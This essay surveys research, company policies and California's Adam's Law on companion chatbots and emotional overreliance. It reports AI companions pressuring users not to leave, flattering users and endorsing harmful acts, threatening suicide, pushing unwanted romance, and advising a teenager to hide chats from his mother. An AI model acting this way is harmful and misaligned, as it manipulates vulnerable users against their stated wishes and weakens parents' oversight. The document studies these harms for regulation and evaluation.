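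De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, chosen at random. After a plain goodbye, people stayed an average of 16 more seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five kinds of pressure prolonged the chat, even a reply in which the chatbot described grabbing the user by the arm. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In 250 prolonged conversations the researchers read, three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

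An extra minute and a half does little harm, and the experiment did not measure loneliness or dependence. The participants were adults who had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Still, the result shows that a single sentence can lead users to act against a wish they have just expressed. In a further experiment, needy and coercive replies made people most inclined to abandon the app and consider it legally at fault. Replies that hinted at a secret kept people longest, but only about 4% of those who stayed after one reacted badly. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore probably miss the most effective tactic.

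Longer relationships are harder to study. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 25 who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions claimed to need care, coaxed users into staying and pushed the relationship forward without being asked. Some started sexual scenes that the user did not want. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning that they benefit the product by exploiting users' impulse to look after a relationship.

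The excerpts are better evidence than users' memories, but the users chose them, and the researchers recruited partly by approaching people who had already posted about their experiences. We cannot estimate how common these behaviours are from sixteen volunteers. We also cannot determine from a chat log whether a company intended the behaviour or the model was imitating lovers in its training text, but a rule against suicide threats by chatbots does not require knowing which.

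### Users who know it is a machine

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched Reddit for teenagers' own accounts of overreliance on AI companions. They narrowed 895,600 posts to 3,930 and sorted 17,053 quotations from those into 53 topics. The teenagers described comfort, a place to explore their identity and practice for real relationships. They also described harm to their sleep and schoolwork, conversations that became romantic or sexual against their wishes, and grief when a company changed the model. Many knew the companion was artificial but still felt guilty or bereaved.

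The title names the three things that the researchers think make the relationship feel mutual: the chatbot answers what the user has just written, remembers, and seems to be somebody. The study cannot show how many teenagers are affected, because the search favoured posts about attachment and distress. The researchers also used a language model to estimate the writers' ages. When they checked 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model had marked as teenage were correct, but it had missed a quarter of the teenage posts.

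Knowing the source of a reply does not protect people from flattery either. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 11 language models with those of people. Across requests for advice of every kind, some of them harmless, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given only descriptions of harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, the models endorsed 47% of them. They also sided with the writer in 51% of cases from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

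Three experiments with 2,405 American adults then tested the effect on users. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a written scenario. In a 2025 preprint of the same research, Cheng and colleagues reported that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain the effects.

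Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect. The harm came from the AI's agreement, not from its friendly tone, so a law that banned "I care about you" but ignored sycophancy would not prevent it. The effect also held across ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, which favours a rule for all users over one for a vulnerable group. It is not known whether the effect lasts, because the study measured intentions immediately after one conversation and did not check whether participants later apologised.

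In the experiment on young adolescents, a chatbot that said it had no feelings did seem less close. The two results are compatible because that chatbot repeated the point in its own replies and spoke impersonally throughout, while Cheng and colleagues changed only the label or the tone. A label tells people what they are talking to without changing what the chatbot says to them.

### What warmth does for lonely people

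Some evidence suggests that AI companions can also benefit users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion reported better emotional and general wellbeing than those without one. Some Replika users have credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts, though this evidence is self-reported.

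The usual explanation is that people feel heard. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) presents the argument that a responsive companion, available at any hour, is especially useful to isolated people. A housebound widow may have nobody else to talk to at night, and a rule that made the chatbot colder would take away some of its benefit to her without providing other company.

In contrast, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a companion. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier sessions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This is a correlation, and loneliness may lead people to use companions as well as result from using them. Both sides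 could easily be right over different periods, because a conversation may comfort someone tonight but, repeated for a year, take the place of evenings out.

Other studies find little change in either direction. Zhao and colleagues point out that their null result for general wellbeing matches earlier studies of similar length. A few weeks may be too short to show an effect, or the average user may not change much while a few people are badly affected.

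The evidence in favour of warm chatbots does not support chatbots that try to keep users from leaving. An app can listen well and still let the user go, as Flourish did 200 times out of 200. The evidence is a reason against a general ban on friendly chatbots, but it does not weaken the case against pressure, blind agreement and demands for loyalty.

### How well the evidence supports each rule

| Conduct rule | Support | What remains open |
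|---|---|---|
| Do not discourage users from leaving | Causal, in adults (De Freitas and colleagues) | Whether repeated delays cause harm, and how children respond |
| Do not affirm users whatever they have done | Causal, in adults (Cheng and colleagues) | Whether the effect lasts or changes what people do |
| Do not tell young adolescents that the chatbot cares about them | Causal for closeness and trust (Kim and colleagues) | Which phrases matter, and whether closeness leads to reliance |
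| Interrupt or limit long daily use | Correlational (Fang and colleagues); causal only for giving up AI for two weeks (Zhao and colleagues) | Whether a limit would help the heaviest users |
| Switch off memory or unprompted messages for minors | Users' accounts of memory (Namvarpour and colleagues); otherwise judgement | The effect of either feature by itself |
| Never threaten self-harm, press for sex or advise a child to keep secrets from parents | Judgement, supported by individual cases (Chen and Hiniker, and the lawsuits) | How often it happens |

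A rule based on judgement can still be strong. The rule against youth workers asking children to keep secrets was adopted without a randomised trial. Evidence matters more when a rule would remove something many people find useful, so the ban on memory needs the most additional evidence.

### A taxonomy of overreliance

Legal duties to assess and audit chatbots, such as those in California's Adam's Law, and engineering guidance, such as the IEEE's recommendations, will depend on someone having a way to recognise the conduct they cover.

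One approach is to look for signs of trouble in users' messages. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of 14 behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, which it defines as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. The taxonomy separately lists 35 harms to the individual, to a particular relationship or to wider social life, so that researchers can check whether reliance and harm occur together instead of assuming it.

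The data came from adults who had donated their Character.AI and Replika chats. Removing pure role-play left 114 conversation histories from 110 people. Three to five annotators read each history and kept the labels that a majority supported. The annotators' agreement before discussion was fairly good, with a median of 0.73 for the behaviours on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

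The table shows how many times annotators found each behaviour and the best F1 score an automatic detector achieved for it. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Behaviour of the user | Times found | Histories | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
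| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Defers to it on emotional judgements | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Is upset when it falls out of its role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Takes on emotions from it | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Fears losing its affection | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Is distressed after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
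| Says that only it can meet their needs | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Sees no need to talk to others | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At least one behaviour appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five histories contained about 60% of the messages the annotators marked. Harm appeared in 12 histories (10.5%), most often as negative emotions, followed by dependency. Some of the distress came from too little warmth, as when one man told Replika that his wife had been unfaithful and it asked for his name.

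Reliance and harm often occurred together, partly because their definitions overlap. "Emotional dependence" is one of the behaviours, "dependency" is one of the harms, and that pair was among the most frequent. Another limitation is that half of the 63 people whose files had usable dates had histories spanning less than about three hours, though a few had histories spanning months.

To build the detectors, Nguyen and colleagues gave three open-weight language models one message at a time, with up to five messages on either side for context, and asked whether that message showed a given behaviour. Twelve of the 14 behaviours met the researchers' standard in at least one set-up. The other two, a user seeing no need to talk to others and a user returning compulsively, were the rarest and among the most worrying, and no detector found a single case of either. Some of the successes are also uncertain.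 The perfect score rests on seven examples from four histories, and each figure in the table is the best result from many set-ups that the researchers tried on the same data.

A bigger difficulty with using such a detector on live chats is that real cases are far scarcer there than in the test sets, which contained one for every four other messages. For example, annotators found the claim that only the AI can meet the user's needs 16 times in 12,726 messages. Suppose a detector catches 15 of the 16 and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the rest. In a test set with 64 other messages, it would raise about one false alarm and appear highly accurate. Across all 12,726 messages, it would raise about 127, and nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their precision figures do not carry over to real use, and they recommend responding to recurring combinations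 of signs rather than to a single message.

All 14 behaviours are things the user does, so a detector could detect that Ewan had begun to confide in his chatbot every night, but not whether the chatbot had encouraged him. A good score also wouldn't show that he was any safer. Saha and colleagues found the same gap throughout research on young people and AI, where teams have evaluated few safeguards and have often measured technical performance instead of protection from harm.

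### Testing a conversation instead of a reply

The simplest way to test a chatbot's own conduct is to send it one message and score the answer. The INTIMA benchmark does this with 368 messages of the kind that people attached to a chatbot might write, and the models tested mostly encouraged the attachment. But a single answer cannot show what happens after the chatbot accepts a small endearment and the user tries a larger one. AnthroBench, which uses five-turn conversations, found that for 9 of 14 human-like behaviours, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn.

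*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to as many as 12 turns and had the simulated user put relational pressure on the chatbot. A language model played one of four adults, among them Ray, a 58-year-old who has recently lost his wife. Ray opens with small talk. In one version, he then expresses more appreciation than the chatbot's help warrants, says he feels a genuine connection with it, and finally treats it as one of the most important relationships in his life. In other versions, he credits the chatbot with a mind, hands over his decisions to it, or combines all three behaviours. In a control version he does none of these things, so the researchers can separate the effect of his growing attachment from how the chatbot ordinarily behaves.

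The experiment produced 800 conversations with eight models from four companies. Two other language models scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the attachment. By the main judge's scores, six of the eight models encouraged attachment significantly more when Ray and the others escalated in every way at once than when they did not. Models from the same company behaved similarly, and the larger differences were between companies. Singh and colleagues infer that training choices matter more than a model's size, which would mean that operators can reduce this behaviour.

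The two judges largely agreed on which models were worse, and their scores had a correlation of 0.80 across all the conversations. Within a single model's conversations, the correlation averaged only 0.47. The judges led to opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, mainly because they used the bottom of the scale differently. If one judge gives a polite deflection a 0 and the other gives it a 1, they can rank the models identically and still disagree about whether a model got worse under pressure. An operator could therefore pass an audit with one judge and fail it with the other. One judge was also the same model that had played the users, and might have the same blind spots in both roles.

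*CompanionBench* (2026) addresses another weakness, that a judge may mistake a show of warmth for help. Its simulated users hold something back and reveal it only if the chatbot earns their trust, so the course of the conversation depends on how the chatbot behaves. Leading models mostly fell short on the substance of support, such as challenging a user when needed instead of agreeing.

Singh and colleagues left children out, partly because a judge might apply a different standard to them. Most of their conversations ended before the 12-turn limit, and even 12 turns would cover only one of Ewan's evenings. A fuller test would simulate a 14-year-old using the same account for thirty evenings, with memory and notifications on, and compare the results with those for a boy who only wanted help with chemistry.

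Such a test would work best with narrow questions. When De Freitas and colleagues had two people decide whether a reply to a goodbye contained emotional pressure, their agreement was at least 0.91 for every app. The task was plainly easier than grading how far a reply encourages attachment, though the figure is not strictly comparable with those for the CoMPASS judges. An inspector could count how many of the thirty goodnights the chatbot answered with a reason to stay, and check whether it ever advised the boy not to tell his mother.

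## The rules companies set for themselves

An operator has its users' real conversations, so it can learn how its chatbot behaves over thirty evenings without simulating a teenager. It can also change the chatbot without waiting for a court or a legislature. OpenAI's regime did the most about relationships of those that Fraser and colleagues compared, so OpenAI is the best test of what a company will do voluntarily.

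In August 2024, OpenAI reported that people testing a voice version of its GPT-4o model seemed to be forming emotional ties to it, according to AllSides (2024). It also warned that a chatbot that remembers personal details creates "the potential for over-reliance and dependence". OpenAI published rules specifically for teenagers sixteen months later, after several lawsuits over suicides and, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*, mounting pressure from lawmakers and bereaved parents.

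### Rules for every user

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, gives each provision a level of authority. Neither users nor companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can switch off "root" rules. Instructions can override defaults. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking ChatGPT to insult them.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made "Respect real-world ties" a root rule. The assistant may not engage anyone in a relationship that undermines their "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", flirt on its own initiative, or escalate emotional closeness. The rule permits companionship within those limits, and OpenAI illustrates them with pairs of good and bad replies. When a user confesses to romantic feelings, the good reply treats the feelings as natural and acceptable so long as the user does not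 withdraw from the rest of life. The bad one claims a special connection and adds, "I see you like they never could", which is much the same thing Ewan's chatbot told him in the third week.

OpenAI protects users less firmly against sycophancy than against closeness, which gets its firmest protection. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults, which users and developers can override. A novelist, for example, may have good reason to want a fawning character. Still, this leaves the weaker protection against blind agreement, which did the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A separate fixed rule does forbid encouraging delusions, the most dangerous kind of agreement.

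### Rules for teenagers

In December 2025 OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, to encourage support from people offline, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what the system is. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

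The principles are root rules. According to the text reproduced by CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, the assistant may not engage a teenager in immersive romantic role-play or first-person intimacy, or present itself as the teenager's partner, even where OpenAI would allow a similar scene for adults. It also may not teach minors to hide messages, symptoms or supplies connected with unsafe behaviour from their caregivers.

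OpenAI tightened these rules in August 2026, when it launched a separate version of its chatbot for teenagers. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says ChatGPT should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The last of these rules best matches Kim and colleagues' experiment with young adolescents. OpenAI had long aimed to follow it with all users. An earlier essay from inside the company, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, argued that giving the assistant a backstory, romantic interests or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence.

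Ewan's case shows how much these provisions cover.

| What Ewan's chatbot did | Closest OpenAI provision | Would it have forbidden this? |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to understand him better than his schoolmates | Root rule on real-world ties | Yes |
| Told him it was always quiet without him | Rule against implying feelings to teenagers | Yes |
| Praised every page of his comic | Default against sycophancy | Probably, unless he had asked for praise |
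| Mentioned a new idea just as he was leaving | Commitment not to optimise for unhelpful time on the site | Unclear, because the commitment concerns OpenAI's aims and not a particular reply |
| Suggested that he need not explain the chats to his mother | Rule against helping minors hide unsafe behaviour | Only if the chats themselves count as unsafe, though the advice fits badly with encouraging offline support |
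| Messaged him about lunch | Outside the Model Spec, which describes the model and not the whole product | No |

OpenAI has a good reason to limit the rule on secrets to unsafe behaviour. A teenager who is working out whether he is gay may have sound reasons not to tell his parents yet, and a chatbot that pressed him to tell them could cause harm. But Ewan's chatbot advised him to hide his conversations with it. A rule against advising children to conceal their chats would cover his case without reducing the other boy's privacy.

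### Age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens

The rules for teenagers don't help a 14-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult. Le360's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for teens* reports that OpenAI estimates age from what users say about themselves, behaviour and account signals, and verification. When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the teenage version and lets adults prove their age.

That default is sensible because an adult placed in the teenage version will notice and can verify their age, but a teenager placed in the adult version has little reason to complain. The most important measure of such a system is therefore the share of teenagers it wrongly classes as adults. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because, if one account in ten belonged to a teenager, a system that classed everyone as an adult would be 90% accurate without protecting any teenagers.

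ChatGPT for Teens began its worldwide rollout on 18 August 2026, and OpenAI expected to finish within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. Anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, gets it automatically. Much of it concerns schoolwork. For example, when a pupil seems to want an essay written for them, ChatGPT can steer them to a mode that works through the problem in steps. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks and regularly identifies itself as AI. They can choose its colours and voices, which OpenAI presents as a way to make it feel personal without resembling a human relationship.

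Parents who link their account to their child's can restrict some features and set quiet hours. In a description carried by the online safety organisation ConnectSafely, OpenAI says it alerts parents when ChatGPT detects acute distress, including possible suicidal thoughts. The August launch added alerts about eating disorders. OpenAI limits what it shares, so parents cannot read the chats.

Quiet hours might have helped Ewan more than any rule about closeness, because they would have ended his sessions at bedtime without anyone having to judge whether the friendship had gone too far. However, his mother had to ask whom he was texting, so she is unlikely to have linked her account to his. The distress alerts probably wouldn't have gone off either, because he was enjoying himself for most of those four weeks.

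### From a written rule to a reply

A sentence in the Model Spec changes a model's behaviour only if OpenAI turns it into something that affects which words the model produces. OpenAI does this at several points.

The first is training. Developers can show a model good replies to imitate, or have it write many replies and reward those that a grader judges to follow the rule. They also use deliberative alignment, a technique that teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI says that different kinds of behaviour often need different techniques, and that deliberative alignment helps but does not fully solve the problem.

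System instructions come next. OpenAI can attach these to a conversation, and neither the user nor an outside developer can override them. OpenAI gives the user's age as one reason to vary the rules this way, so the same model can respond differently to a 15-year-old and a 45-year-old.

Other software runs alongside the model. One program estimates the user's age, and others check the conversation for signs of danger, such as distress, which triggers a switch to a less emotive model. OpenAI has also released its teen safety policies for outside developers to use with gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies messages according to a written policy. Programs of this kind are better suited to enforcing content rules than a rule against encouraging dependence.

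Finally, OpenAI tests the model against the rules and corrects the failures it finds. It gives several reasons why models still fall short. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite. No training covers every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in a new situation. For example, a model that refuses when a teenager asks it to be his girlfriend may have learned only to avoid the word "girlfriend", and could still tell Ewan that the evenings are quiet without him. Training on users' approval makes this kind of failure more likely.

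### What the compliance figures measure

OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports results from testing the company's models on 596 prompts that cover 225 specific points in the Model Spec. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

| Model | Replies that complied |
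|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine's parents blame for his death, is probably real, although Guo and Wolfe note that older models are at a disadvantage because OpenAI has changed the rules since training them. Scores stopped rising after GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts are not weighted by how often each situation arises or how much it matters, so the results do not mean that ChatGPT breaks the rules in 13% of ordinary conversations. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

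A more basic limit for conduct standards is that the test averages fewer than three prompts per point, and each prompt is a short, everyday conversation in which nobody is trying to trick the model. The multi-turn experiments showed that such prompts miss conduct that appears only later, so a model could pass every prompt on real-world ties and still drift over a month of conversations with Ewan. Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer conversations.

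In October 2025 OpenAI updated its default model to recognise emotional reliance, which it defines as signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. Search Engine Journal reports that, by OpenAI's internal evaluations and clinicians' reviews, the update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. That is a large improvement, but a relative figure doesn't show how many responses still fall short. An 80% cut could mean a fall from 50 bad replies in a hundred to 10, or from 5 to 1.

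With ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI began adding evaluations for under-18s to its system cards, the reports it publishes alongside new models. It names five areas, all of them content topics: self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. The list omits emotional dependence and implied feelings, although the launch announcement presents the rules on both as major improvements.

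### Character.AI, Meta and Anthropic

In October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued it, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours of chat a day, and it said they could still use the characters to make stories and videos. This let the company avoid deciding how affectionate a character may be with a 15-year-old. But the policy depends on age checks, and it does not help vulnerable adults, such as a lonely 19-year-old. It also gave teenagers who were attached to a character less than a month to prepare. Fraser and colleagues criticise companion companies in general for making such changes abruptly and without consulting users.

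Meta's case shows what a company may write in rules it does not expect outsiders to read. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what its chatbots could say. One provision allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so its writers had considered where to set the limit. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked.

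Later that month Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them, and that it would limit the characters they could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters altogether until it had a new version with parental controls. The provision permitting romantic conversations with children was not public until a journalist obtained the document, which is a strong argument for making companies publish such rules.

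Anthropic has allowed only adults to use its Claude app, so its written rules deal with reliance at any age. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 allows the model to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted, caring friend is. These provisions resemble OpenAI's rule on real-world ties but rely more on the model's judgement, and an inspector would find them harder to test than a ban on romantic language.

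### How far self-regulation can go

Fraser and colleagues credit companies with being able to move fast and knowing what is technically feasible. OpenAI's record supports both. It added a detailed rule on relationships to its Model Spec two months after the Raines sued, and added its principles for teenagers less than two months after that. Companies also have evidence that outsiders lack. De Freitas and colleagues had to build a simulated user to find out how apps respond when a user says goodbye, whereas an operator could count the replies in its own logs.

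The companies moved quickly only after the lawsuits. OpenAI had identified emotional reliance in 2024, while Character.AI made its largest changes after a death and Meta after a leak. In these cases, self-regulation worked best when people outside the company were threatening it with harsher consequences.

A company can also reverse its decisions. Fraser and colleagues recount how OpenAI reduced the simulated emotion and attachment characteristic of GPT-4o, then restored some of the intimacy, with stronger safeguards, after protests from users who felt they had lost someone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT could act like a friend, but "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". The users' distress was real, so greed alone doesn't explain the reversal. But it shows that the people most attached to a warm chatbot will press a company to keep it that way,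 and that the company gains by agreeing.

Fraser and colleagues compare the result to pollution. The company keeps the revenue from long and intimate use, while families and health services deal with much of the harm when it goes wrong. OpenAI addresses this worry by committing to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or time on the site that doesn't help them. The commitment is valuable, but an outsider would need to see OpenAI's training objectives and internal experiments to check it.

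Fraser and colleagues judged OpenAI strong on relationships and weak on accountability and transparency, based on documents available up to January 2026. The August rules on dependence and implied feelings strengthen the judgment on relationships, at least for teenagers. OpenAI has improved on transparency. It has published its test method and overall scores, and independent researchers have been able to audit its models against the Model Spec because the document is public.

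Accountability has changed much less. OpenAI still writes the rules, designs the main tests, grades them with its own model and decides which results to release. If Ewan's mother believed that ChatGPT had broken the rule on real-world ties, she could cite the Model Spec, but no independent body enforces it. She would have to turn to the courts or a state attorney general. A published rule could support a claim of deception there. That possibility also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

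Competition is another obstacle. Explaining why it gives outside developers so much freedom, OpenAI writes that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". If a rule against clinging to users has this effect, a company that adopts it may lose customers to one that does not. OpenAI seems to accept that voluntary rules are not enough. In its proposals for Europe, it asks policymakers to require all AI providers to identify and reduce risks to minors through under-18 safety policies, and in California it backed a ballot measure on children's use of chatbots.

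## California's Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It lists fourteen things that operators must try to stop a chatbot from doing with a user under 18. Nine concern how the chatbot treats the child, regardless of topic, so the law's rules cover much of the conduct that bereaved parents had alleged in court.

### A weaker law, a veto and a ballot measure

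California's first chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Steve Padilla wrote it and later co-wrote Adam's Law. SB 243 requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knew to be minors, an operator also had to disclose that they were talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. These rules would have done little for Ewan, who knew he was writing to a machine and would have had to chat for three hours before the first reminder.

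The legislature had passed SB 243 in 2025, along with a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, reproduced in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), he called such interactions "abhorrent" but warned that the bill might lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". His concern was reasonable, because a determined user can get a language model to write almost anything. An operator could hardly promise that such conduct was unforeseeable, so its safest response would have been to exclude everyone under 18.

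In early 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it covered age assurance, risk assessments, privacy, audits and enforcement. A coalition of child-safety and civil society groups objected to the measure and to OpenAI writing its own regulations. Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and limits on enforcement. The sponsors halted the campaign. Padilla and two members of the Assembly, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, built on the measure's framework when they wrote Adam's Law. The Senate passed the final version by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 69 to 4. OpenAI supported the bill, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning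 teens from 'addictive' social media*.

### Who has to comply

Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. As Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026), this definition depends on what a system can do rather than how the company markets it, so it probably covers some general-purpose assistants. It excludes customer service bots, certain video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The law also exempts employers that provide a chatbot only to their own staff and colleges that provide one only for educational use, but it has no such exemption for schools.

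An operator that excludes children must determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but the rules on behaviour, settings and audits don't apply to it. Companies can therefore do what Character.AI did in 2025 and end open-ended chat for minors. Newsom had objected to a bill that might force companies to exclude minors. Under Adam's Law, they may still decide that excluding minors is cheaper than following the rules for serving them.

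### The fourteen behaviours

An operator that admits children must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen behaviours. The news organisation CalMatters (2026) publishes the enacted text and its earlier drafts. The statute lists the behaviours together, and the table sorts them into content and conduct. The last column gives an estimate of how much an inspector would have to read to spot each one.

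| Behaviour towards a child | Kind of rule | What an inspector would read |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or serious harm to others | Content | One message |
| Trying to diagnose or treat a health condition, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device | Mostly content | A short exchange |
| Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material | Content | One message |
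| Depicting the child or anyone else in such material | Content | One message or image |
| Discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or suitable adult | Conduct | A short exchange |
| Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often | Conduct | A short exchange |
| Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Conduct | One message |
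| Asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going | Conduct | One message |
| Showing advertising in the chat that breaks the law's limits | Advertising | The advert and the data behind it |
| Expressing or simulating romantic interest | Conduct | Usually one message |
| Claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship | Conduct | One message |
| Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | Conduct | Sometimes one message, often many |
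| Praising or flattering out of proportion to the context | Conduct | The praise and whatever it is about |
| Encouraging the child to get round parental controls or conceal use | Conduct | One message |

An inspector could check compliance with seven of the nine conduct rules by reading a single message or a short exchange. That makes the list much easier to enforce than a general ban on fostering dependence. Even the rule on emotional reliance concerns what the chatbot encourages, not the child's state of mind. But a chatbot could stay just within every rule each evening and still make a child dependent on it over a month.

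The rule on reliance will also be the hardest for engineers to apply. The "relational" replies in Kim and colleagues' experiment would probably break it, and perhaps the rule on claiming emotion as well. The "transparent" replies would comply, but far fewer children preferred them, so operators who follow the law may lose some popularity.

The law's wording is strong on some parts of Ewan's case and uncertain on others. The chatbot's advice that his chats could stay between the two of them would almost certainly count as encouraging him to conceal his use. California has thus closed a gap in OpenAI's own rule, which covers only secrecy about unsafe behaviour. The statute also leaves chatbots free to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying, which matters when a child is in danger from a parent.

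The chatbot's remark that it might understand Ewan better than his schoolmates do less clearly breaks the law. The law forbids claiming an understanding "based on a special or unique relationship", and an operator could argue that the chatbot mentioned no relationship. The message that it is always quiet without him implies a feeling but doesn't claim one. It is also debatable whether offering an idea for the next chapter "discourages" a break, although De Freitas and colleagues found that hints of this kind kept people longest. Praising every page of a comic is excessive only if the pages don't deserve it.

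The phrase "reasonable measures" limits all fourteen rules. If a chatbot writes a forbidden sentence, a prosecutor would still have to show that the operator did too little to prevent it, for example by not testing for it or by ignoring complaints. This is fair, because no training method makes a model follow its rules every time. It also explains why this law could survive where AB 1064 did not, since an operator can prove that it took precautions but not that its model is incapable of a bad reply.

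### Settings that only a parent can change

The law also requires an operator, by default, to switch off persistent memory and push notifications for children, limit a continuous session to one hour, and limit total chatting on its companion chatbots to two hours a day. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings.

This last rule would have helped Ewan, whose mother did not know what he was using. OpenAI's quiet hours require a parent to have linked an account, while California's defaults protect a child even if the parent has done nothing. Under those defaults, the chatbot could not have saved the detail about his lonely lunches for later use or messaged him about it the next afternoon.

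The definition of memory excludes information that the operator needs to keep a child safe, identify a user or apply the user's preferences, including educational ones. A dyslexic pupil could therefore probably save a preference for short sentences instead of explaining the dyslexia every evening. Other schoolwork is harder to fit into these exclusions. A 14-year-old who wants to return on Tuesday to Monday's chat about an essay may need a parent's permission, because the law exempts stored conversations only for users aged 16 and 17.

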